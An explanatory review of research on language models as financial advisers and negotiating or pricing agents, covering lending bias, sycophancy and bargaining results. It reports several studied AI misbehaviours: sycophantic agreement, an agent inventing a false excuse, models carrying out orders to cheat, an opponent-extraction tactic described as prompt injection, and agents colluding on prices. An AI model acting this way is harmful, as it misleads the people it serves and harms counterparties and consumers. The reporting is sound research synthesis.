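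In the simulation, advice based on women's original prompts led to about 4 per cent less wealth at 60 than advice based on men's. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) includes more obvious differences, such as advising a man to keep an emergency fund of six months' expenses and a woman three, though single examples don't show how common such differences are.

The gaps in lending can be far larger. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had turned down. Each model received every application twice with identical finances, once with data for the actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and once with data for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income.

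Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 per cent of the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 34.0 per cent of the same applications when the neighbourhood was white. A version of Llama trained for finance also had large gaps, and Qwen2.5 7B had smaller ones. Mistral 7B made almost the same decisions regardless of neighbourhood. But when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, so those applicants would have more to fix before reapplying.

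By contrast, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found almost no racial gap in credit decisions when the cue was the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 per cent of applications with typically white names and 27.13 per cent of those with typically Black names. The decision differed in only 22 of 1,500 pairs, and each group was favoured in about half of those. A lender who tested only names could miss a bias that works through neighbourhoods.

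Telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions, including one that the neighbourhood's make-up must not influence the decision. None consistently narrowed the gaps, and some widened them. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), which tested Gemma and Llama models, a plain instruction not to discriminate increased measured bias by 45 per cent in university admissions and 137 per cent in hiring.

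Removing sensitive information from a prompt is safer than telling the model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to disregard race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave without that information. A lender doesn't need to include a neighbourhood's minority percentage in the prompt. Other details, such as an address, could still reveal similar information, so the lender would have to repeat the paired test after deleting the field.

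### Agreement with the client

Models also tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked for guidance, and in 18 per cent of those where they pushed back. Personal finance made up 11 per cent of the guidance conversations. Another Claude model graded the conversations, so the rates are approximate.

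An investment adviser should follow a client's preferences about risk, but those preferences shouldn't change what a company earned last year. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested this with questions about company filings that have a known answer. In one condition, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In another, the prompt included beliefs and preferences that the researchers had written to conflict with the right answer. These are the shares of correct answers:

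| | No user opinion | User proposes a wrong answer | Conflicting preferences | Conflicting preferences, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy under open disagreement but lost nearly half its accuracy when given background information about the user. Neutral background text lowered these models' accuracy by at most 6 points, so the extra length doesn't explain the drop. The user preferences in the background information were a deliberate worst case, and ordinary ones would presumably do less harm. The last column shows results when a second model tried to remove the preferences before the first one answered. Removing them makes sense for a question about accounts, but not for one about how to invest, where the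 answer should depend on them.

Sycophancy does not necessarily lead people into worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 economic tasks, including dividing a portfolio. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot made 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after the chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than their counterparts who had no chat. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected the opposite.

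The likely reason is that the chatbot also supplied facts and counterarguments, while users expected some flattery and discounted it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that this protection fails when people mistake selected evidence for a fair sample, which makes even a perfectly logical person overconfident. Consistent with both accounts, choices converged less among people who rarely used AI. They also converged less when Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, though they didn't move apart. Convergence alone doesn't make a portfolio better, but the ordinary chatbot slightly improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer.

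### Following advice and judging it

People seem to treat a model's recommendation as one opinion to weigh against their own. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, and offered a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, and could revise their choice. Both models had worked from the same product data in 2024.

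Of the participants, 81 per cent changed their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway towards the recommendation. Overall, about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. At that rate, if one model recommended 80 per cent shares and another 40, their users would end up about 15 percentage points apart. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. A short explanation of the recommendation made no clear difference either.

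Advice does not always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed what they did when incentives were at stake.

People are not good at judging which advice to follow. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 participants played investors with set preferences, discussed shares with a model and rated the shares. The researchers compared these ratings with an expert's. Participants who used two versions of the adviser trusted the extroverted one more and were more satisfied with it, although it gave worse advice. They might have been more careful with their own money, but they would still have lacked an expert's knowledge.

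The main argument for using a language model's financial advice is that people may have no better option. Human advisers are expensive and sometimes have conflicts of interest, and Anthropic found that some users had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. Someone with no adviser and no emergency savings gains a good deal from advice to build up a reserve and put long-term savings in a broad fund, even if the exact percentages are debatable. When the model only gives advice, the person also has a chance to catch a mistake before moving any money.

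That chance helps only as far as the person can use it. A client can easily notice that the advice ignores their debts, but is much less likely to notice that it would have them spend too little in retirement, or that ticking the next box on a risk question would have moved a third of their savings. They could discover the effect of the risk question by asking again with a different answer, but they would have to know to check.

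### Adviser or delegate

If people often can't judge advice, they might get better results by letting the model act for them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip had a private value that differed between players, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate that moved for the player. The help was optional on every turn.

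More participants preferred the adviser (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The model's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them. Some of the delegate's benefit went to players who weren't using it, who gained 21.6 per cent more. There was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the person who did it.

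The result doesn't carry over easily to savings. In the chip game, the experimenters gave every chip a value, so the model is told what the person it acts for wants, and overruling a good proposal is a mistake. A client who overrules a suggested portfolio may be adding information that the question left out. A model deciding on the client's behalf would have acted without that information.

Interviewing people first can draw out some of that information. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people agreed on the sale of a web domain, and GPT-4.1 then questioned each side in private and proposed a revised deal. The revision took effect only if both sides accepted it, which 87 per cent of the pairs did. Pairs who had this help rated their satisfaction with the outcome 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs who did not.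 Yang and Nyarko take acceptance as a sign that the new deals were better, but it is weaker evidence than the measured gains in the chip game, because people can accept bad advice and be satisfied with it.

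## Bargaining and buying on someone's behalf

People can ignore poor advice, but an agent that bargains for them commits their money. They often see only the finished deal, and they can tell little from the price alone about how well the agent bargained. Someone who pays $65 for a used bicycle doesn't know whether the seller would have taken $40.

A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If a seller would accept $40 and a buyer would pay $90, any price in between leaves both better off, and they bargain over how to divide the $50 gap. Unlike the players in an ultimatum game, each side can make many offers, and neither knows the other's limit.

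### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Those answers went into the agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend.

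A program then called on the agents at random in a Slack channel, where they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading had started, and the agents never checked a deal with the people they acted for. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

Most of the volunteers said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. They had chosen to join and worked for the company that makes the model, so other people may be less enthusiastic. The experiment also didn't include a version in which the employees haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether Claude got better prices than they would have.

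### What a stronger model was worth

Three other versions of the market ran alongside the real one. In the real version and one of the others, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of being Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants didn't know which version was real or how the versions differed.

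These are the estimated effects of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
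| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the model mattered. The price estimates compare each item with itself across versions, so they don't depend on who owned the better items. One buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle from the same seller for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

The price effects are 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was $20.05. Anthropic compares them with the median price of $12, which makes them look like a fifth of the price, but the effects are averages, so the average price is a fairer comparison. In the real market, each person took part in about 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales. At roughly $2.50 a deal, the weaker model would have cost its user about $14 over the week, plus the value of the deals it failed to make.

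Another published comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the buyer's model. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the item-by-item estimate of $2.45, and some of the excess may reflect which items those pairs traded.

An Opus agent in a mixed market may have made its extra deals by winning trades that would otherwise have gone to a colleague's Haiku agent, rather than by adding to the total number of deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199.

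### Worse deals that seemed fair

After the trading, participants reviewed what their agents had done in all four versions, without knowing which models had acted for them. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals without noticing.

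The evidence that people did not notice their worse deals is weaker than the evidence that the deals were worse. An average of 4 on that scale can mean that every deal seemed fair, or that as many seemed unfair to one side as to the other. Participants also ranked the four versions by what they had ended up with. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real preference, because with so few people the data are consistent with anything from about 41 to 78 per cent of users preferring Opus.

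People would still be unlikely to reliably notice a loss of $2.50 on a used book or a toy. They could compare versions in this experiment only because Anthropic had run the market four times. A real customer sees one price from one agent. If a weak agent costs its customer 12 per cent on every purchase, the customer would need some outside comparison to find out.

### What an agent knows about its principal

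One employee's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste perfectly, but the purchase was useless to him. Better bargaining could not have prevented this, because the agent didn't know he had one.

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), tested this kind of knowledge more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare the agent's estimate of their taste with their own ranking.

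Of the 45 possible pairs among ten books, the agent put about 27 (61 per cent) in the same order as its person did, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for spending someone's money, because an agent choosing between two books would pick the one the person likes less about four times in ten.

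Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. For books, a longer interview might therefore help more than a better negotiator. When the buyer knows exactly what they want, such as a particular phone, price matters more, so the agent's bargaining skill should matter more too.

### Offers that count

Haggling in ordinary language is hard to score because an agent that writes that similar chairs sell for $50 may be making an offer or just quoting the market. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, removed this ambiguity by giving models one command to send a message, another to make a binding offer, and a third to accept or reject the other side's offer. Models could also look up past prices, walk away, and write private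 notes that the opponent couldn't see.

The researchers drew the items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Five models from 2025 each negotiated with every model, including a copy of itself, as both buyer and seller. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over all 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of at most ten rounds. The prompt gave each model its reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. For 400 of the items, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both.

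With the buyer's limit written as b, the seller's as s and the agreed price as p, the buyer's share of the gain is

(b − p) / (b − s)

and the seller gets the rest. If the limits are $200 and $100 and they agree on $170, the buyer gets 30 per cent and the seller 70. These are the averages over all opponents for items where a good deal was possible:

| | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
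|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

The gaps between pairings are even larger. With limits of $100 and $200, the published shares imply that a buyer using o3 against DeepSeek-V3 would pay about $138, while a buyer using Gemini 2.5 Flash against o3 would pay about $188.

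Sellers usually got more than half of the gain. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the seller names the first price. The price lookup may also have helped sellers. The lowest price the seller would accept was never more than 90 per cent of the lowest past price, so any past price that either side quoted was higher than the seller needed. But when DeepSeek-V3 played itself, the two sides split the gain almost evenly.

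### Opening high, then giving way

When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at an average of 3.04 times its own limit, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then came down faster than any of them, giving up on average 55 per cent of what remained above its limit each round. If its limit was $100, a typical sequence of prices would be $304, $192 and $141. A buyer with a limit of $200 can't accept the first price but can accept the second, which may look like a bargain after $304.

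This is why o3 could get the largest share and also close the most deals, even though those two goals might seem to conflict. It also means different buyers paid different prices for the same thing. o3 got 88 per cent of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 per cent when selling to a copy of itself. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller finds out how much each buyer will pay and charges accordingly.

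As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse, giving up 67 per cent of its remaining bargaining room each round, the most of any buyer, and finishing soonest. The researchers conclude that an accommodating buyer gets a smaller share and also fewer deals. The claim about the smaller share is convincing, but the claim about fewer deals is odd, since a buyer who gives way quickly ought to reach agreement more often. The concession rates cover only the negotiations that ended in a valid deal. Flash seems to have conceded quickly in those and walked away from many of the others, so its lost deals may have had little to do with conceding.

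The comparison also covers only five models, and their strategies were not assigned at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of a strategy from other differences between models such as o3 and Flash. The prompt recommended ambitious opening offers and gradual concessions, so the scores partly measure how well each model followed that advice.

The pattern matches evidence from human bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which patient buyers paid less and experienced buyers and sellers did better. They also cite earlier bargaining programs, trained on eBay records rather than built on language models, that outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and haggling for longer. o3's approach could plausibly work on people too, but none of the 15,000 negotiations involved a person.

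Training can change how readily a model concedes, but it can easily go too far. In one study, researchers trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but reduced the number of deals they closed. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share. The reward in that second stage didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal, so it did little to teach the models the difference.

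### Limits that fail against one opponent

For the other 200 items, the seller's minimum price was higher than the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. Any agreement meant that at least one model had broken its instructions by accepting a price outside its limit.

None of the five buyers went over budget in more than 0.4 per cent of these negotiations. However, the prompt made them check every deal against their limit step by step, and a shopping assistant without that routine might overspend more often. Sellers broke their limits more often than buyers did. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum 2.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9 per cent, while o3 never did.

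GPT-4.1 and Flash sold below their minimums only when the opponent was o3. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5 per cent of its negotiations with o3, and Flash in 9.5 per cent. Each seller met five opponents equally often, so these sales fully account for the overall averages of 2.3 and 1.9 per cent. A company that had tested GPT-4.1 only against the other four would have seen no such sales, but would then have lost money on about one in nine impossible deals with buyers using o3.

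Software can largely prevent this failure. If binding offers go through a separate command, the program that registers them can refuse any price beyond the principal's limit, even if the model has been persuaded to offer it. This check can't stop a bad price within the limit, and such prices accounted for most of the money that one side lost to the other in these negotiations.

An average over items can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17 per cent of the gain when its budget was in the lowest fifth and 30 per cent when it was in the highest, because a wide gap between the limits leaves room for mistakes. o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44 and 50 per cent. Someone who tested Flash on an expensive item would overestimate how well it buys cheap ones.

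Other failures appear only when more than two parties are involved. In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on tasks in which several simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and larger teams sometimes stalled.

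The remedies were fairly simple. Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. For group orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, which simulated a market with agents as both buyers and sellers, likewise found that results worsened as the market grew. It also found a bias towards speed and that some agents could be manipulated.

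### Warm agents and tough ones

The largest test of how to instruct a bargaining agent was an online competition that MIT ran in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents instructed by 278 people in over 40 countries. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any difference between them came from the instructions.

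In the final round, the agents haggled over a chair and negotiated a rental contract and a job offer. The rental and job negotiations each covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who badly wants an early move-in date could accept a longer lease in return if the landlord cares more about the lease length than the date.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). Warmer agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article by Walsh published by MIT's business school, reports that many participants had expected a ruthless agent to win. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents earned less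 than colder ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their long conversations were more likely to end without one.

Whether a warm agent earns more than a tough one therefore depends on how much a failed negotiation costs. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $100 for a chair. A warm agent closes 90 per cent of deals at $140, so it averages $36 per negotiation above that minimum. A tough agent closes 70 per cent at $150 and averages $35. If another buyer is waiting with an offer of $130, a failed negotiation still earns $30, so the warm agent averages $39 and the tough one $44.

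In the competition, an agent that reached no deal scored nothing in the negotiation over the chair and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the one over a contract. These low scores for failing to agree favoured warmth. Warmth also wasn't assigned at random, and people who write friendly instructions may write better ones in other respects.

An agent can be polite while asking three times its minimum, so these results need not conflict with o3's success as an aggressive seller. In both tests, the successful agents also avoided losing the deal. The best seller among the five models opened very high and then conceded fastest.

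The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations had instructions to prepare at length before its first offer. It worked out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and kept this reasoning hidden. It also left the second-best impression on its opponents.

One of the agents that claimed the most value instead asked its opponents outright to reveal what they were prepared to offer, and many of them complied. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text from someone else as an instruction to follow. A human negotiator would probably have dismissed the request. The opponents later rated the encounter badly, which put the agent in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it made. Because these were single encounters, the bad impression would not have harmed the agent outside the competition's scoring.

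### Tone, numbers and the choice of model

In Project Deal, some employees asked for a friendly agent and others for a hard bargainer. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold, and buyers who gave them paid no less. Items from sellers who gave them sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all the difference.

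An asking price is also an instruction, and it may have had more influence than the tone, though the sellers who asked for more may just have owned better things. People chose their own instructions but were randomly assigned a model, so the experiment is much better evidence about models than about instructions. With 69 people, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

Project Swap addressed part of this by rerunning every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Anthropic found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, which supports the earlier result. The MIT competition is compatible with this finding. It used only one model, so it shows that instructions matter when the model stays the same, but not how much a better model would have added. Its participants had also spent days refining their instructions, whereas the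 employees in Project Deal answered a few questions in an interview.

Telling a model to bargain in a tough tone probably helps the person it represents much less than choosing a capable model or setting a clear price limit. Asking it to prepare carefully does seem worthwhile.

### Invented facts and dishonest orders

A delegate can also harm its principal, or the other side, by saying things that aren't true. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologised for a slow reply and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online and had lost track of its role as an agent. The dog outing went ahead and no harm was done, but an invented detail about the condition of a bicycle could harm a buyer. Paliskara and colleagues also found agents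 making unsupported claims about other people.

These agents had no instruction to deceive anyone. People may also delegate because it lets them benefit from dishonesty without having to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) by paying people according to the die rolls reported. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they had a machine report them and set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

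The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, to either a person or a language model. People didn't always make more dishonest requests of a model than of a person. But the models were far more likely than people to carry out an order to cheat completely. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, so current ones may behave differently.

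"Get me the best price" is an open goal, much like the profit end of that scale. A seller who would never lie about a faulty latch might give an agent that goal and not ask how it sold the bicycle. A human agent might refuse to lie. On this evidence, the models of the time were much less likely to refuse, so the instruction needs to rule out false claims.

### Whether the games predict the bargains

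The evidence suggests that how much a model cooperates in social dilemmas is a poor guide to how it will bargain on someone's behalf. Affonso, for example, found that more cooperative models demanded no less in bargaining games.

The market experiments also suggest that a more cooperative model isn't necessarily a weaker bargainer. Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than Haiku 4.5, although it cooperated much more often in Affonso's games (where the two faced different opponents). In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second as bargainers, but in the simulated company that Yadav and colleagues built, o3 mostly withheld information while Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated best.

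A likely reason is that a bargaining prompt sets a goal, which can override a model's cooperative default as it did in the repeated games. Bergemann and colleagues gave their models a formula for profit and several paragraphs of tactics. Once the goal is set, performance depends mostly on skill at the task, which a prisoner's dilemma with two moves hardly measures.

Even a bargaining test may not predict how a model bargains in the other role. With failed negotiations counted as zero, DeepSeek-V3 got 33 per cent of the available gain as a buyer and GPT-4.1 got 32 per cent. As a seller, DeepSeek-V3 got 46 per cent and GPT-4.1 got 55 per cent, so a firm that chose between them on their buying results would pick the weaker seller.

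## Many models deciding in the same market

A model's minor tendencies can matter a great deal when thousands of copies share them. A bargaining agent that concedes too quickly costs one person a few dollars, but if most buyers use the same model, they all concede too quickly and sellers can raise their prices.

### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose 1,000 savers each have an agent that manages their shares. On a day of mildly bad news, selling is a mistake, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of making it. If the agents err independently, about 100 sell, and almost always between 70 and 130. If they are copies that all respond to the news in the same way, there is a 90 per cent chance that none sell and a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 do, which could crash the price.

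Each saver's agent has the same 10 per cent chance of a mistake in both cases, so testing a single agent wouldn't reveal the difference. What differs is ρ, the correlation between any two agents' choices. If p is the chance of a mistake and n is the number of agents, the standard deviation of the share that sells is

√( p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) )

For 1,000 agents, this is about 1 percentage point when ρ is 0, 9.5 points when ρ is 0.1, and 30 points when ρ is 1. Adding agents shrinks only the part divided by n. When ρ is 0.1, a million agents would still give 9.5 points, so even a weak shared tendency keeps the errors from averaging out.

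Copies of a model don't always make the same decision, because sampling adds some randomness and users write different prompts. But the decisions of some of the newest models change very little for either reason, which makes a single agent easier to rely on but also makes many agents more alike. In the gambles described earlier, GPT-5.6 switched to the sure amount at the same point under nearly every wording, so nearly all the GPT-5.6 agents in a large group would switch together.

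### The same choice at the same time

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples of agents making the same choice. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". No agent gained anything by choosing that name, so this is fairly clean evidence that copies of a model choose alike.

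In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent gains by sending requests more often than the others, which is also why people overload ticket websites, so the agents' similarity may not be the main cause. But a more varied group might have included some agents that sent one request and waited.

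In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their total score. Anthropic presents these cases as examples and doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

### Why competition should push prices to cost

Identical choices can also hurt people outside the group, and pricing is the best-studied case. The standard model is the Bertrand game. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which cost them $10 a pair. A hundred customers will each pay up to $20 for a pair. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal.

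If both shops charge $20, each sells 50 pairs and makes a $500 profit. A shop that cuts its price to $19 sells all 100 pairs and makes $900, while the other makes nothing. The other shop can then charge $18, and so on. The undercutting stops only when the price is at or just above $10, so in theory two competitors are enough to remove nearly all the profit.

Repetition changes this, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every shop charges $20 until one of them cuts its price, and then all charge $10 for good. With n shops, charging $20 earns each of them $1,000/n a round, while cutting to $19 earns $900 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price pays if the chance of another round is at least

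1 − 10/(9n)

This is 44 per cent for two shops, 63 per cent for three and 86 per cent for eight. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain with more sellers. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level, whether by explicit agreement or only by responding to each other's prices.

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct messaging, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

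The agreement on minimum prices is plainly collusion. The price matching without messages is weaker evidence, because honest competitors in a Bertrand game also end up charging the same price, equal to cost. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires comparing the prices with a competitive benchmark, and Anthropic doesn't report the price at which the agents matched.

### Prices set by language models

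In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents each set the price for one seller over 300 rounds. Each agent was given both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its own next round. The agents couldn't message each other and weren't told that the competitor was a model. Their prompts instructed them to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest colluding.

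The two products in this market differ slightly, so the more expensive seller keeps some customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. At prices p₁ and p₂, the number of units that seller 1 sells is

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. If each seller considered only the current round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. At 1.92, either seller can still gain by undercutting the other. If one drops its price to 1.65, its profit rises from about 34 to 41, while the other's falls to about 19.

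These are the averages over the last 50 rounds, next to the two benchmarks:

| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, with a reminder that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, with a reminder to protect profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The researchers did 21 runs with GPT-4 for each of two reminders, one about protecting profit and one about lower prices. The profit reminder led to clearly higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, agents with the profit reminder also answered correctly that lower prices sell more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

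Two years of better models had not removed the tendency to price above the competitive level. In runs from February 2026, GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues describe the average as about halfway, but that is true of the median, 1.72.

The agents seem to set higher prices partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a higher price. This is much better evidence than the notes alone. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war, so there are probably other causes too. The agents also followed a competitor's price cuts and increases, which would count as reciprocity in a prisoner's dilemma.

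Not every model colludes as readily. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the reminder about profit, prices exceeded the competitive benchmark in 76 per cent of runs but exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5 per cent. The one-sentence reminder about lower prices was enough to remove the problem for this model, bringing the average price below the competitive benchmark.

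Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Deducting the damages an overcharging seller could expect to pay brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller with random prices pushed them below the benchmark for such a market. Changing the payoffs worked better than changing the instructions, as it did with the contracts in the social dilemmas.

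### Markets with different sellers

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same model with the same instructions. Real sellers use different models, write their own prompts and see different data, which should make collusion harder. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more than the ones it tested, but still less than people do.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, making the agents differ in one way at a time. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

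| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three identical patient agents | 36% |
| Four identical patient agents | 11% |
| Five identical patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or information between the models cut the overcharge by more than half. A difference in model size barely reduced it, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Collusion disappeared when a language model competed against a simpler program that learns what to charge by trial and error.

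The results for five sellers seem to conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which groups of up to eight colluded. The private channel could explain the difference, since explicit agreement makes it much easier for a large group to keep colluding. We would need Anthropic's price levels to compare the five-seller results with the version without messages.

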